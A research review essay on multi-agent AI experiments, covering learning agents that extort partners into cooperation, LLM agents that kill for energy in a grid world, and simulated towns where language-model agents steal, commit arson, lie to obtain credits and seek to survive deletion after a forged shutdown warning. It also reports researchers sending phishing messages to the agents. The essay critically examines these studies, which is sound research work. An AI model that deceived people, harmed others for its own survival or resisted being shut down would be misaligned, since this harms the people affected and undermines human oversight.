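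The original rule assumes that each agent can see the other's parameters. The team tested it with and without this access in a game where two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, and this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the partner's policy from its behaviour. The method is also inconsistent when both agents use LOLA, because each assumes that its partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) set out to fix this.

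### Reciprocity without a special learning rule

In newer work, agents with memory cooperate, and the proposed explanation is extortion, which works because an agent that adapts to its partner can be steered. For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its victim gets −1, suppose an extortioner cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner's best reply is to always cooperate, which gives it an average of 0.2 per round and the extortioner 1.4. The partner is exploited but still does better than the 0 it would average by always defecting.

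In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), Meulemans, Kobayashi and other Google researchers trained agents that could observe many successive games, and so could see their partners learn. These agents learned to extort naive learners. When two of them met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. But groups made up only of such agents never escaped mutual defection. They needed some naive learners in the group, because playing against those is how an agent learns that it can change a partner's behaviour.

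This team also measured attacks directly, in a two-player game called CleanUp-lite. Players earn rewards for apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river, and either player can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. When agents could see their partners learn, they zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with naive partners, they got those partners to zap less but also to do most of the cleaning.

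Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, then removed most of the special machinery. One of their two training methods was an ordinary algorithm in which each agent treated the others as part of its environment, just as naive learners do. Unlike in the naive case, the agents remembered the whole 100-round game and played half of their games against simple opponents with randomly drawn habits, without being told which kind of opponent they were facing. On average over ten training runs, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

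Removing either the variety of partners or the uncertainty about them led to mutual defection. Agents that trained only against another learner, or were told their partner's identity at the start, had no need to work out what sort of partner they had. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that must learn how to treat its partner during the game can also be influenced during it, and that two such agents extort each other into cooperating. They tested these steps separately. An agent trained against a frozen, adaptable partner learned to extort it, and two extorting agents then moved towards cooperation, though with the ordinary algorithm some pairs later returned to defection.

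In this game, the agents cooperated only when they were uncertain about their partners. That does not fit easily with a simple realist reading, because Mearsheimer's theory treats uncertainty about others as a cause of conflict. The comparison is limited, though, because the agents were unsure about a partner's habits, not about whether it might destroy them. Defection lowers the partner's score but never removes the partner from the game.

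Naive learning, in which an agent ignores the other agent's learning, is not enough to produce defection, because one of the algorithms that reached cooperation is also naive. The Gathering agents lacked memory, which is more basic than accounting for another agent's learning, so the gap g between how they treated peaceful and hostile rivals was close to zero by design.

Researchers have only recently begun testing whether the same methods work on language models. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) simplified the idea behind LOLA into a rule that makes an agent more likely to take actions that benefit both sides if the interaction has gone well for it so far. If it has gone badly, the rule pushes the agent toward actions that are worse for its partner. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies this rule to open-source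 language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in bargaining games, with the aim of making the models cooperative but hard to exploit.

### Shared rewards, other algorithms and unfamiliar partners

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a wider comparison, with nine games built to run fast on graphics processors. Three are variants of the commons game: one has an open map, one has two rooms with one entrance each, and one has rooms with two entrances each, so defending a room takes two agents. In Clean Up, the apples depend on a clean river. In Coop Mining, an agent can dig iron alone for 1 point or gold with others for 8 points each. The team trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and varied how much other agents' rewards counted relative to an agent's own.

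| Average return | Own reward only | Others' rewards count half | Fully shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons, open map | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Commons, single-entrance rooms | 71 | 311 | 338 |
| Commons, two-entrance rooms | 69 | 292 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 |

Agents that earned only their own rewards stripped the open commons, leaving about one apple on the map, compared with about 24 under a shared reward. In Clean Up they earned nothing at all. The best result there came from a mixture, perhaps because an agent with a fully shared reward finds it hard to tell which of its actions helped. (Agents with a built-in preference for others' rewards also did better, collecting about 255 on the open commons at the most altruistic setting and 80 at the most selfish.)

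These results cast doubt on whether the recovery in Perolat and colleagues' game generalizes. Selfish agents in the single-entrance rooms can guard a doorway and zap intruders, yet they did hardly better than agents on the open map. Several differences between the games could explain this. In the newer version, apples grow back at a top rate of 0.025 per step instead of 0.1, and there are seven agents instead of twelve. Zapped agents also respawn, and if they return quickly, an agent gains little by driving them off. Guo and colleagues don't report how often agents zapped each other, so their results can show whether restraint in harvesting broke down but not whether fighting increased.

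The learning algorithm can affect how much agents cooperate even when they share a goal. In Clean Up, PPO agents with a shared reward cleaned about 110 river tiles. Agents trained with another method, which splits the team's expected reward into a sum of individual contributions, cleaned about 14. Low cooperation in a game like this can therefore result from a weak learning method rather than a conflict of interest.

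Even the scale of the rewards can affect whether agents cooperate. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which agents learn to reward each other for good behaviour. The method produced high cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no longer did so when the team rescaled the payoffs, even though the payoffs kept the same order and greed and fear were both still present. The type of social dilemma is therefore not enough to predict what learned agents will do.

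Agents face a harder test when they meet partners they never trained with, and this test is important for AI systems from different developers. Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on shared rewards with agents trained on their own individual rewards. On the open commons, a single selfish agent could ruin the harvest for everyone by taking the last apple in a patch. With single-entrance rooms, it took more than one, because a selfish agent that had emptied one room had to find its way into the other. The cooperative agents had learned restraint among themselves but had not learned how to deal with an agent that showed none. An older benchmark, DeepMind's Melting Pot, systematically tests how agents cope with new partners, which the newer suite does not attempt.

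### How much of the scarcity result is left

The best-supported part of "scarcity breeds attack" is the incentive behind it. In both Gathering and the commons game, agents rewarded only for their own apples learned to remove rivals who reduced their harvest when they could do so at little loss to themselves. The two games have different rules, but their agents used nearly the same learning method, and both experiments came from overlapping teams at one laboratory.

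The link between aggression and visible scarcity is weaker, since the commons agents kept attacking when resources were plentiful. The idea that attacking makes everyone worse off is also weaker, because it was false up to a point in the commons game. The weakest claim is that agents with an incentive to attack will do so. Memory, varied partners and a way of influencing how a partner learns can all lead selfish agents to cooperate under payoffs that make naive learners defect, and in CleanUp-lite they also reduced zapping.

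No experiment has yet tested agents that can see each other learn in both scarce and rich worlds. CleanUp-lite had such agents but did not vary scarcity, while the agents in Gathering, where scarcity did vary, had no memory. Training agents with memory against varied partners in Gathering, at several levels of apple supply, would show whether reciprocity holds up when apples are scarce and a rival's absence is worth most. If beam fire still rose steeply as apples became scarce, the 2017 result would look much less like a by-product of using simple agents.

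## What happened when language-model agents had to survive together?

In DeepMind's games, a tagged player always came back. Experimenters have since put language models in worlds where an agent that runs out of energy is permanently removed. One is a small grid world from the University of Tokyo. Another is a simulated town that the New York startup Emergence AI ran for about two weeks at a time. Most of the headlines about violent AI societies came from the town experiment.

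### Killing for energy on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs compete for resources. Their agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to take a step and 1 to stand still, gains 50 by reaching an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can use 150 units to reproduce if fewer than 60 agents are alive. Each agent sees the 5-by-5 area around it, and can give energy to another agent in view or kill that agent and take its energy.

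The prompt describes these rules and sets no goal. At every step, each agent receives its energy level, a list of what is nearby and its own notes from the last three steps. It then fills in a form with lines for its thoughts, its move, sharing, attacking and sending a message. Nobody tells the agents to attack, but the form lists attacking as an option at every step. The phrase "attack and kill" seems not to have mattered much, since milder wordings led to similar behaviour in preliminary tests.

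In the test behind the best-known figure, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source on the map. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps, or about 40 if it kills its neighbour at once. Sharing and killing only move energy between the two, so neither could survive for long whatever it did. The agents saw only the part of the map near them, so they couldn't know there was no energy to find, and in many trials they searched for it together until both died.

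A second test sent a single agent north to fetch treasure, with a warning that the poison on the way would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
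| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

In their summary, Masumori and Ikegami report attack rates above 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level, almost certainly by attacking in five of six trials. They don't state how many trials they ran, but all the attack and sharing percentages are multiples of one sixth, and the standard deviations also fit six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared 0.333 times on average with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is exactly what two gifts in one trial and none in the other five would give. Attacks in five of six trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100% (a 95% interval). The attack rates of zero are also uncertain, since a model that attacks in a third of trials would still get through six without an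 attack about 9% of the time.

The two researchers' results contradict their further claim that aggression appeared only in larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller of the two Geminis, attacked in half its trials, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the larger models of their families, never attacked.

The paper's main conclusion is that the models have something like a survival instinct, absorbed from human writing. GPT-4o's behaviour fits this, since it killed for energy and mostly refused to enter the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a counterexample, because it attacked its neighbour in half the trials, supposedly to stay alive, yet walked into lethal poison every time because the prompt told it to. GPT-4o-mini is also a doubtful case, because it fetched the treasure only half the time even when the path was safe. A single drive to survive would have to be very weak in some situations and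 strong in others, so it explains little.

The effect of the word "game" is harder to interpret. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks from five in six to one in six. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o had therefore been acting on a genuine survival instinct rather than playing to win. But a model that continues whatever story it is given would also change its behaviour when the story changed, even though the energy, map and rules stayed the same. The drop could also be due to chance, because with so few trials a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

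The study also does not isolate the effect of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues trained the same kind of agent with scarce and with plentiful resources, but Masumori and Ikegami did not run the two-agent test with plentiful energy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked occasionally in a larger simulation with energy sources, up to 60 agents and 1,000 steps. That simulation differed from the two-agent test in too many ways for the comparison to show how much of the killing was due to scarcity.

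### A town that supplied forbidden tools

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a far richer setting. Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. They have more than 120 tools, or commands, for actions such as moving, talking, voting, writing and running code. They keep diaries and records of their relationships, and they receive New York's weather and the daily news. Each run lasts 15 days.

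Agents lose energy constantly and die when they run out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Every few days the agents present their recent achievements to one another and vote on who deserves more credits. They can also give credits away or steal up to ten at a time. Unlike the Tokyo prompt, this one includes survival in the agents' ultimate goal, which is to live, explore and thrive.

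Emergence AI gave agents tools for punching, stealing and arson and describes all three as explicitly prohibited, but the prompts are less clear. The prompt calls physical violence criminal, yet the same passage lists punching and intimidation as ways to restore "Influence", one of four needs agents must maintain. Theft is described as "not recommended", illegal and risky. The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act, then tells agents to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". None of the five articles in the town's original constitution mentions theft, assault or arson.

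The assigned roles also encouraged conflict. The prompt for the "conflict mediator", an agent called Anchor, includes the lines "You manufacture productive conflict" and "Complacency is the enemy", and it recommends physical confrontations. In the town run by Grok, another agent punched Anchor on the first day, and Anchor punched back with a message about punching "the complacency out". This behaviour is hard to call spontaneous, because the model was repeating its prompt. Every town had the same roles, so they can't explain the differences between towns, but they make the totals a poor guide to what agents would do without such prompting.

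The town also has an authority over the agents, so it isn't an anarchy in the realist sense, even though headlines correctly describe it as lacking human oversight. If 70% of the agents back a proposal, a separate administrator program carries it out, and proposals can redistribute credits or delete an agent. The agents could therefore create and enforce rules if enough of them agreed.

### Crime and survival came apart

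Emergence AI's May 2026 announcement, *Emergence World*, gives the totals that the press repeated. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four models.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | none, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | none, within seven days |
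| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 |

The press figures are therefore accurate, but they don't show that violence destroyed the societies. The town with the most crime kept everyone alive, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died because they did too little to maintain their energy. Agents in this world die only if they run out of energy or the others vote them out, so a punch can't kill anyone. Avaz's *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, a Bosnian newspaper report, breaks Grok's 183 crimes down into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. The thefts may have left some agents unable to recharge, but the published totals don't show how many died that way and how many had earned too little.

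Akkil and colleagues apply the label "collapse" inconsistently. They define it as the loss of more than half the agents before the end of the run, which happened in Grok's town, GPT-5-mini's town and the mixed town, but they gave the label only to Grok's. They classified GPT-5-mini's town as "dysfunction", which they define as having an intact population, although all ten of its agents had died.

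A "crime" in these totals is a successful use of one of the three forbidden tools. Voting to delete another agent, the most direct way to kill one, doesn't count. The totals also depend on how long a town lasted. Gemini's town recorded nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it ran almost four times as long. Violations made up a similar share of all actions in the two towns, 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok.

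The crime count also leaves out lies. Claude's town had no recorded crimes, but it did worst on lying. Akkil and colleagues had another language model look for deception in the logs and checked its findings against the record of credits. They confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none left, compared with 3 in Gemini's town. Most of the cases came from a few episodes in which an agent sent the same plea to several others, so 18 overstates how common the lying was.

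The published figures for the mixed town are inconsistent. The company's announcement gives 352 crimes, while the research paper reports 237 violations. The paper also lists 28 arsons by an agent called Flora in one place and 56 in another. The totals may differ because they come from different runs or different ways of counting, but either way they are too uncertain for fine comparisons.

### The model, the rules or luck

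Shaastra (2026), a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote of the five towns that "The result each time was chaos." That is wrong about Claude's agents, who cast 332 votes in the town hall and all survived. OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, makes the opposite mistake by saying that Gemini as well as Claude "maintained order". Desmarais's Euronews article was more careful in its text than in the caption above it, and attributed the theft and intimidation to only some of the agents.

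All four single-model towns had the same rules, roles and starting credits, yet two recorded two crimes or fewer, which is evidence that this structure alone didn't cause the violence. Emergence AI never varied the structure, so the experiment doesn't show that it is unimportant. Gemini's agents might have stolen much less if recharging had been free, and Claude's might have begun stealing if it had cost ten times as much.

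It takes multiple runs to tell how much of the difference comes from the models. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" but published figures for only one run per town, which they chose as representative. They report that each town's general character stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied. They don't say how many runs they did or give results for the others, and they released logs only for the representative runs.

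The missing number of runs matters a lot. Suppose the four models were equally prone to violence, and every run had an even chance of sliding into a feud. If each town ran once, there would be a 7 in 8 chance that the four results would not all match, so a split like the one Emergence AI reported would be weak evidence that the models differ. If each town ran three times, the chance that every model would give the same result in all three of its runs would be only 1 in 256. The company's brief remark about consistency is therefore better evidence of a difference between the models than any of the crime totals, though outsiders can't check it.

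The large number of recorded acts can't make up for a small number of runs. Agents retaliate, so 683 crimes may all descend from a handful of early quarrels. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that they declared each other romantic partners, grew disillusioned with the town's government and set fire to several buildings. Mira later expressed regret and lobbied for her own deletion. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three violations, though its role called for confrontation. All three agents ran on the same model in the same town, so Flora and Mira's shared history seems to have mattered a great deal.

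Emergence AI draws its most ambitious conclusion from this mixed town. It argues that safety is a property of the whole population, because Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves turned to intimidation and theft there. The evidence is three acts by one agent, Kade, out of more than 8,000 actions by the two Claude agents. After Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened her once and stole from her twice. This looks more like retaliation against Flora than like adopting the town's habits, and the other Claude agent committed no violations.

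Grok's agents changed more, with a violation rate of 4.6% in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the restraining influence of the peaceful majority. But Grok played only three of the ten roles in the mixed town. In its own town, it also played the mediator, the resource strategist and others whose instructions invited conflict. The company would have to rotate the models through the roles over many runs to separate the influence of neighbours from that of roles.

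Even a well-replicated difference would be a difference between particular versions of the models. Emergence AI chose cheaper versions because running ten agents for two weeks is expensive, and the version of Grok it used lacked extended reasoning. A result for that version is weak evidence about Grok in general and even weaker evidence about AI as a whole.

### The case for long, open-ended runs

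Emergence AI compares ordinary tests to exams, with one task, a clean environment and a score within hours. It argues that companies will leave real agents running for weeks, among other companies' agents, and that small habits can grow over that time into behaviour no short test would reveal. An agent's memory fills up, it forms alliances and enmities, and it reacts to changes other agents have made.

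Some of the company's own data supports this. The model searching the logs flagged nothing in Claude's town for the first nine days, then began flagging deceptions. A week-long test would have flagged nothing there. The argument is weaker for crime, because the towns' crime levels clearly differed within the first week, and the fighting in Grok's town started within hours.

Belinda Chiera, deputy director of the Industrial AI Research Centre at Adelaide University, told Live Science that short tests miss drift and long-term instability, but that open-ended worlds make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. She regards Emergence World as a stress test of what could happen, not a forecast, and would use it alongside shorter, controlled tests. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, also told the press that the results don't directly predict the real world.

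Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of Pathway AI, was more critical. He thinks such worlds are useful for generating hypotheses but not ready to support strong claims about autonomy or to certify that agents are safe, and he warns against "overinterpreting single runs". He thinks long tests become science only when researchers can reproduce a sudden change in behaviour, alter the conditions that led to it and explain it. He also doubts that an open-ended world makes its agents autonomous, since many of them follow detailed guidance, a description that fits Anchor.

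Researchers can keep the threat of death but remove most of the world's complexity, which makes it much easier to run the experiment many times while changing one rule. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes a world in which agents use energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate, with larger models using more per token. Agents regain energy by completing jobs or receiving donations, and they shut down when they have none left.

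### The second experiment

Emergence AI instead added more events. On 29 June 2026 it started a new set of towns with the same ten characters and newer, mostly more powerful models. According to Qubit's Hungarian report *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), seven towns each ran on a single model (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5), and an eighth ran on a mixture. An agent that spent 24 hours without energy was permanently deleted.

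This time the researchers attacked the towns. On day 4 they sent phishing messages that promised free credits to agents who ran a piece of code. On day 10 they forged a town hall notice warning that human lawmakers were planning to shut down leading AI projects, including the town. On day 13 they introduced a search tool, openly described as coming from a hack, that let any agent read the others' private diaries.

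Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reported the outcome for Bloomberg. The vote in the headline came after agents had accepted false information from other agents without checking it. That is a worrying failure for any system that makes decisions by vote, but it is a failure of judgement about evidence, and it need not involve any wish to remove a rival. Agents also looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed that humans might end the experiment. Here the researchers had supplied both the threat and, through the rules of the town, a reason to care about it. (Whether deletion from a simulation is a real stake for a language model is a separate question.)

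Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация*, a Bulgarian report, says that every town ran for more than two weeks except the one with only Grok agents, which ended on the fourth day. The first experiment used a different version of Grok, and its town died out after about the same time, so that first collapse is less likely to have been pure chance. But the agents in the later Grok town reportedly failed to cooperate and ran out of energy, which is closer to what killed the GPT-5-mini agents in the first experiment than to a war. The GPT-5.5 town lasted the full two weeks, so dying out early is not a fixed trait of OpenAI's models.

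The planned attacks make the later events harder to interpret. Grok's town ended on the day the first attack, the phishing campaign, began, while the other towns lasted long enough to go through all three attacks. Running a second town for each model, with the same agents and no attacks, would have helped show whether the phishing contributed to the end of Grok's town.

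## Have simulations tested realist predictions directly?

Emergence AI kept the structure of its towns fixed, but realist predictions are mostly about what happens when structure changes: how many states there are, how much power each has, and whether attacking is easier than defending. Since the 1970s, researchers have built artificial worlds where they can change these things directly. Simple programs represented the states in early versions, and language models have replaced them in recent ones.

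### States that conquer each other on a map

The early simulations involve no learning. The researcher divides a map into cells, treats each cell as a state and writes the rules the states follow. *From Agents to Outcomes* (Pepinsky, 2005), a critical review of this kind of work, gives a simple example. A state compares its resources with those of its neighbours, then attacks one neighbour. It wins half the time. The winner takes the loser's cell, and the next round starts from the new map. The researcher runs the program many times to see whether several states survive in some kind of balance or one takes the whole map, then changes a rule and runs it again, which can't be done with a real war.

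Under exactly these rules, though, hegemony is inevitable. Conquest removes states, nothing creates new ones, and some state always attacks, so one state eventually controls the whole map. A balance can last only if the programmer adds something that stops attacks, such as alliances or a reluctance to fight equals, or something that creates states, such as secession. A run that ends in hegemony is therefore evidence about anarchy only if the rules also allowed other outcomes.

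Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built the pioneering model of this type in 1977, on a map of hexagons. Their states attacked neighbours they judged weaker, and those judgments could be wrong. The balance of power tended not to last, as states disappeared one after another, often until a single empire was left.

Stoll and Cusack (1990) took this approach further in *Exploring Realpolitik*. They thought that political theorists had stated the key concepts of power politics too vaguely to test, and that turning them into a computer program would require exact definitions. To program *balancing*, for example, someone has to specify which states join a coalition and when.

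Another simulation, *The management of power in a warring state system*, compared three policies: balancing against strong states, collective security (in which states join together against an aggressor) and laissez-faire. Collective security, the idealist policy, did better than its realist rivals at helping individual states survive and at preserving a system of several states. Since no world government enforced the policy, this counts against the idea that anarchy alone determines how states fare. Realists' main objection to collective security is that states will break their promise to help when helping is against their interests. The simulation doesn't answer this objection, because simulated states keep such a promise if the programmer wrote it into their rules.

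Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) simulated predatory states alongside states that fought only to defend themselves, and varied their alliances and the advantage of defence over attack. Cederman found that defensive alliances and strong defences could make hegemony more likely, whereas realists usually expect them to preserve a balance of power. A plausible reason is that good defences stop most predators from growing, so the first one to break through faces no rival of its own size.

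These results depend heavily on details that the theories leave open. Pepinsky points out that states may produce one pattern if they always attack above some ratio of power, and another if their chance of attacking rises gradually with that ratio. He complains that modellers pay little attention to theorists' disputes about what the international system is like, so it is unclear whether their findings would hold under different assumptions. However thoroughly its results are checked, a rule-based simulation can only show what follows from the behaviour that the researcher chose for the states.

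### Language models in a game of attack

A researcher who uses language models as agents sets the situation and lets the agents choose what to do. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, by the Oxford political scientist Maxim Chupilkin, two copies of a model each choose between "attack" and "do nothing" in every period, without seeing the other's choice. Any attack ends the game. Otherwise it stops after ten periods, but the agents don't know how long it will last.

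Chupilkin then made one change at a time. He added a third agent, told the agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send public messages. Each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) played each version 20 times, for a total of 80 games per version.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first period |
|---|---|---|
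| Two agents, unknown length | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 of 65 |
| Known end after ten periods | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 of 80 |
| Public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 of 34 |

Chupilkin concludes that the models respond to structure much as theory predicts. More actors and a known end point make war more likely, and communication makes it less likely. Each change had the same direction of effect in every model, except that communication had no effect on Sonnet, which already never attacked in the baseline.

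The payoffs make this a weaker test of realism than it looks. The prompt ranks four outcomes for each agent, from best to worst: attacking a peaceful rival, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. This is the ranking in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, so greed alone can justify an attack. A test of Waltz's claim about states that want only safety would have to rank mutual restraint first, as in a Stag Hunt.

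The prompt also ranks the outcomes without giving them numerical values. Chupilkin left these out because any values would be arbitrary and might lead the models to do arithmetic. But a ranking alone doesn't determine whether attacking is sensible in a game that may continue. Suppose a peaceful period is worth 3 and a successful surprise attack is worth 4. Two peaceful periods are worth more than the attack. If the attack is worth 100, it takes 34 peaceful periods to exceed it. Both sets of values fit the same ranking, so we can't call a model rational or rash for attacking in the first period.

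### Messages that nobody had read yet

Almost all the wars began in the first period, so most of these results concern opening moves. The agents hadn't learned anything about each other by then, so trust and retaliation had no chance to develop. In the baseline, 29 games were still peaceful after the first period, and only one of those later ended in war.

Agents write a message at the same time as they choose an action, and the other agent sees it only in the next period, so no agent had read a message when it made its first choice. Yet when agents could send messages, first-period wars fell from 51 to 33, while later wars stayed at one. Practically all of the reduction in war therefore happened before any agent had received a message.

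Chupilkin attributes the reduction to signalling, reciprocity and shared rules, and quotes agents doing all of these. GPT-5, for example, proposed that either side should announce an attack one period in advance. Such exchanges may have helped keep peaceful games peaceful, but the baseline games hardly ever broke down after the first period either, so the messages could have prevented few breakdowns. It seems more likely that the models behaved differently because the prompt mentioned a channel for messages. The prospect of building trust later may have influenced them, or the mention of communication may have made the game sound friendlier. An experimenter could separate the effect of mentioning the channel from the effect of the messages by telling agents about the channel but never delivering their messages.

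### Why a known end led to war

Backward induction is the usual explanation for war in games with a known last period. In the last period there is no future to protect, so both agents attack. In the second-to-last period, restraint can't prevent that attack, so they attack then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first. Gemini's private notes contain these steps and the conclusion that attacking from the start was the only rational strategy.

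That argument comes from games that continue after somebody defects. In this game, an attack ends play, so the attacker also gives up the payoffs from the remaining periods. If a surprise attack is still worth 4 and a peaceful period 3, and mutual attack is worth 2, then agents that both attack in period 10 get 2 each. An agent that expects the other to hold back in period 9 can attack and get 4, or hold back too and get 3 + 2 = 5. It should hold back, and the case for doing so is stronger in earlier periods. Attacking immediately is still reasonable for an agent that expects an attack, but it is no longer the only rational choice.

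Gemini's conclusion follows if the ranking applies once, to how the whole game ends. The prompt doesn't specify this, and in the baseline Sonnet instead described peace as a series of good outcomes that an attack would cut short. The 100% figure therefore combines the effect of a known end with how each model interpreted the scoring.

Sonnet probably also behaved differently from the other three models here. In games with a known end, 20 wars began after the first period, and Sonnet played 20 of these games. Chupilkin doesn't report timing by model, but the counts also match in the three-agent games, where six wars began late and Sonnet had six wars. If the 20 late wars were Sonnet's, it kept the peace for nearly seven periods on average before an attack, while the other models attacked in the first period. Sonnet's pattern looks like ordinary opportunism towards the end of a game.

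### What a third agent adds by itself

The rise in the war rate from 65% to 81.3% with a third agent is consistent with the realist view that a world of several powers is more dangerous than a world of two. However, a third agent also adds another potential attacker, which would raise the war rate even if no agent changed its behavior.

Suppose each agent attacks with probability p, independently of the others. Two agents stay at peace only if both hold back, so the war rate is

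1 − (1 − p)².

Setting this to 0.65 gives p of about 0.41. With three agents, the war rate becomes 1 − (1 − p)³, or about 79%. On this calculation, the larger number of agents alone accounts for about 14 of the 16 percentage points, leaving only two to attribute to multipolarity.

However, the calculation treats the four models as if they were one. If half the models always attacked and half never did, the war rate would be 50% with two agents and still 50% with three, because a third agent would not start a war among the peaceful models and the others would already be fighting every time. Applying the formula to the average two-agent rate would give 65%. Differences between models always make the true benchmark lower than the pooled one, so each model needs a separate comparison.

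The averages that Chupilkin reports with each model left out in turn are enough to recover every model's war rate.

| Model | War with two agents | Expected with three, same habits | Observed with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 71% | 81% |

The benchmark is now about 71%, so roughly ten percentage points need another explanation. Most of them come from Sonnet. Its expected rate is zero, but that estimate is uncertain, because a model that goes to war in 5% of its games would still have about a one-in-three chance of playing 20 games without a war. If Sonnet behaved the same way in both versions, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six of its wars fell in the three-agent games. This is some evidence of a real change, but weaker than the table suggests,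 because Sonnet was singled out only after all four models' results were known.

The war rate is a poor measure for the other three because their rates were already close to 100%, so the number of attackers is more informative. Of the 52 wars between two agents, one agent attacked in 25 and both attacked in 27, so 79 of the 160 agents attacked (49%). With three agents, 14 wars had one attacker, 18 had two and 33 had three, so 149 of the 240 agents attacked (62%). If the agents' habits had stayed the same, this share should have stayed near 49%, and all three agents should have attacked in about 18 games rather than 33.

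The models therefore did attack more readily when they faced two rivals. This fits the realist argument, since an agent with two rivals is more likely to be attacked and has more reason to strike first. This result is more convincing than the one Chupilkin emphasizes, because simply adding agents would not produce it.

The three-agent game still tests only part of what realists say about multipolarity, because it doesn't allow balancing. An attack has no target and ends the game for all three agents, so the third agent can't defend a victim or join the weaker side.

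### Eighty games from four models

Twenty games played by copies of one model from the same prompt give a good estimate of how that model behaves, but much less information about how the next model will behave. The 80 games in each version therefore aren't 80 independent pieces of evidence about language models.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

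where n is the number of games, m is the number of games per model and ρ is the share of the total variation that lies between models. If copies of one model were no more alike than copies of different models, ρ would be 0 and all 80 games would count. In the baseline, where the war rates run from 0% to 95%, ρ is about 0.7. The 80 games are then worth about six independent ones for estimating how often language models in general go to war.

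Comparing two versions of the game is less of a problem, because each model can serve as its own control. Adding a third agent raised the war rate by 5, 10, 20 and 30 percentage points in the four models. Treating each model as one observation gives an average increase of 16 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 34. The interval for the effect of messages runs from a 60-point reduction to a 15-point increase. Chupilkin reports much smaller margins of error. His regression adjusts for each model's average belligerence, but it treats every game as a separate observation and assumes that a rule change affects all models equally. His figures are reasonable for these four models. For models in general, the fact that no model moved in the wrong direction is more reassuring than the size of the average effect.

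The condition with a known end produced 28 more wars than the baseline. Sonnet accounted for 20 of them, which shows how much one model can affect the total. The other models' war counts had little room to rise.

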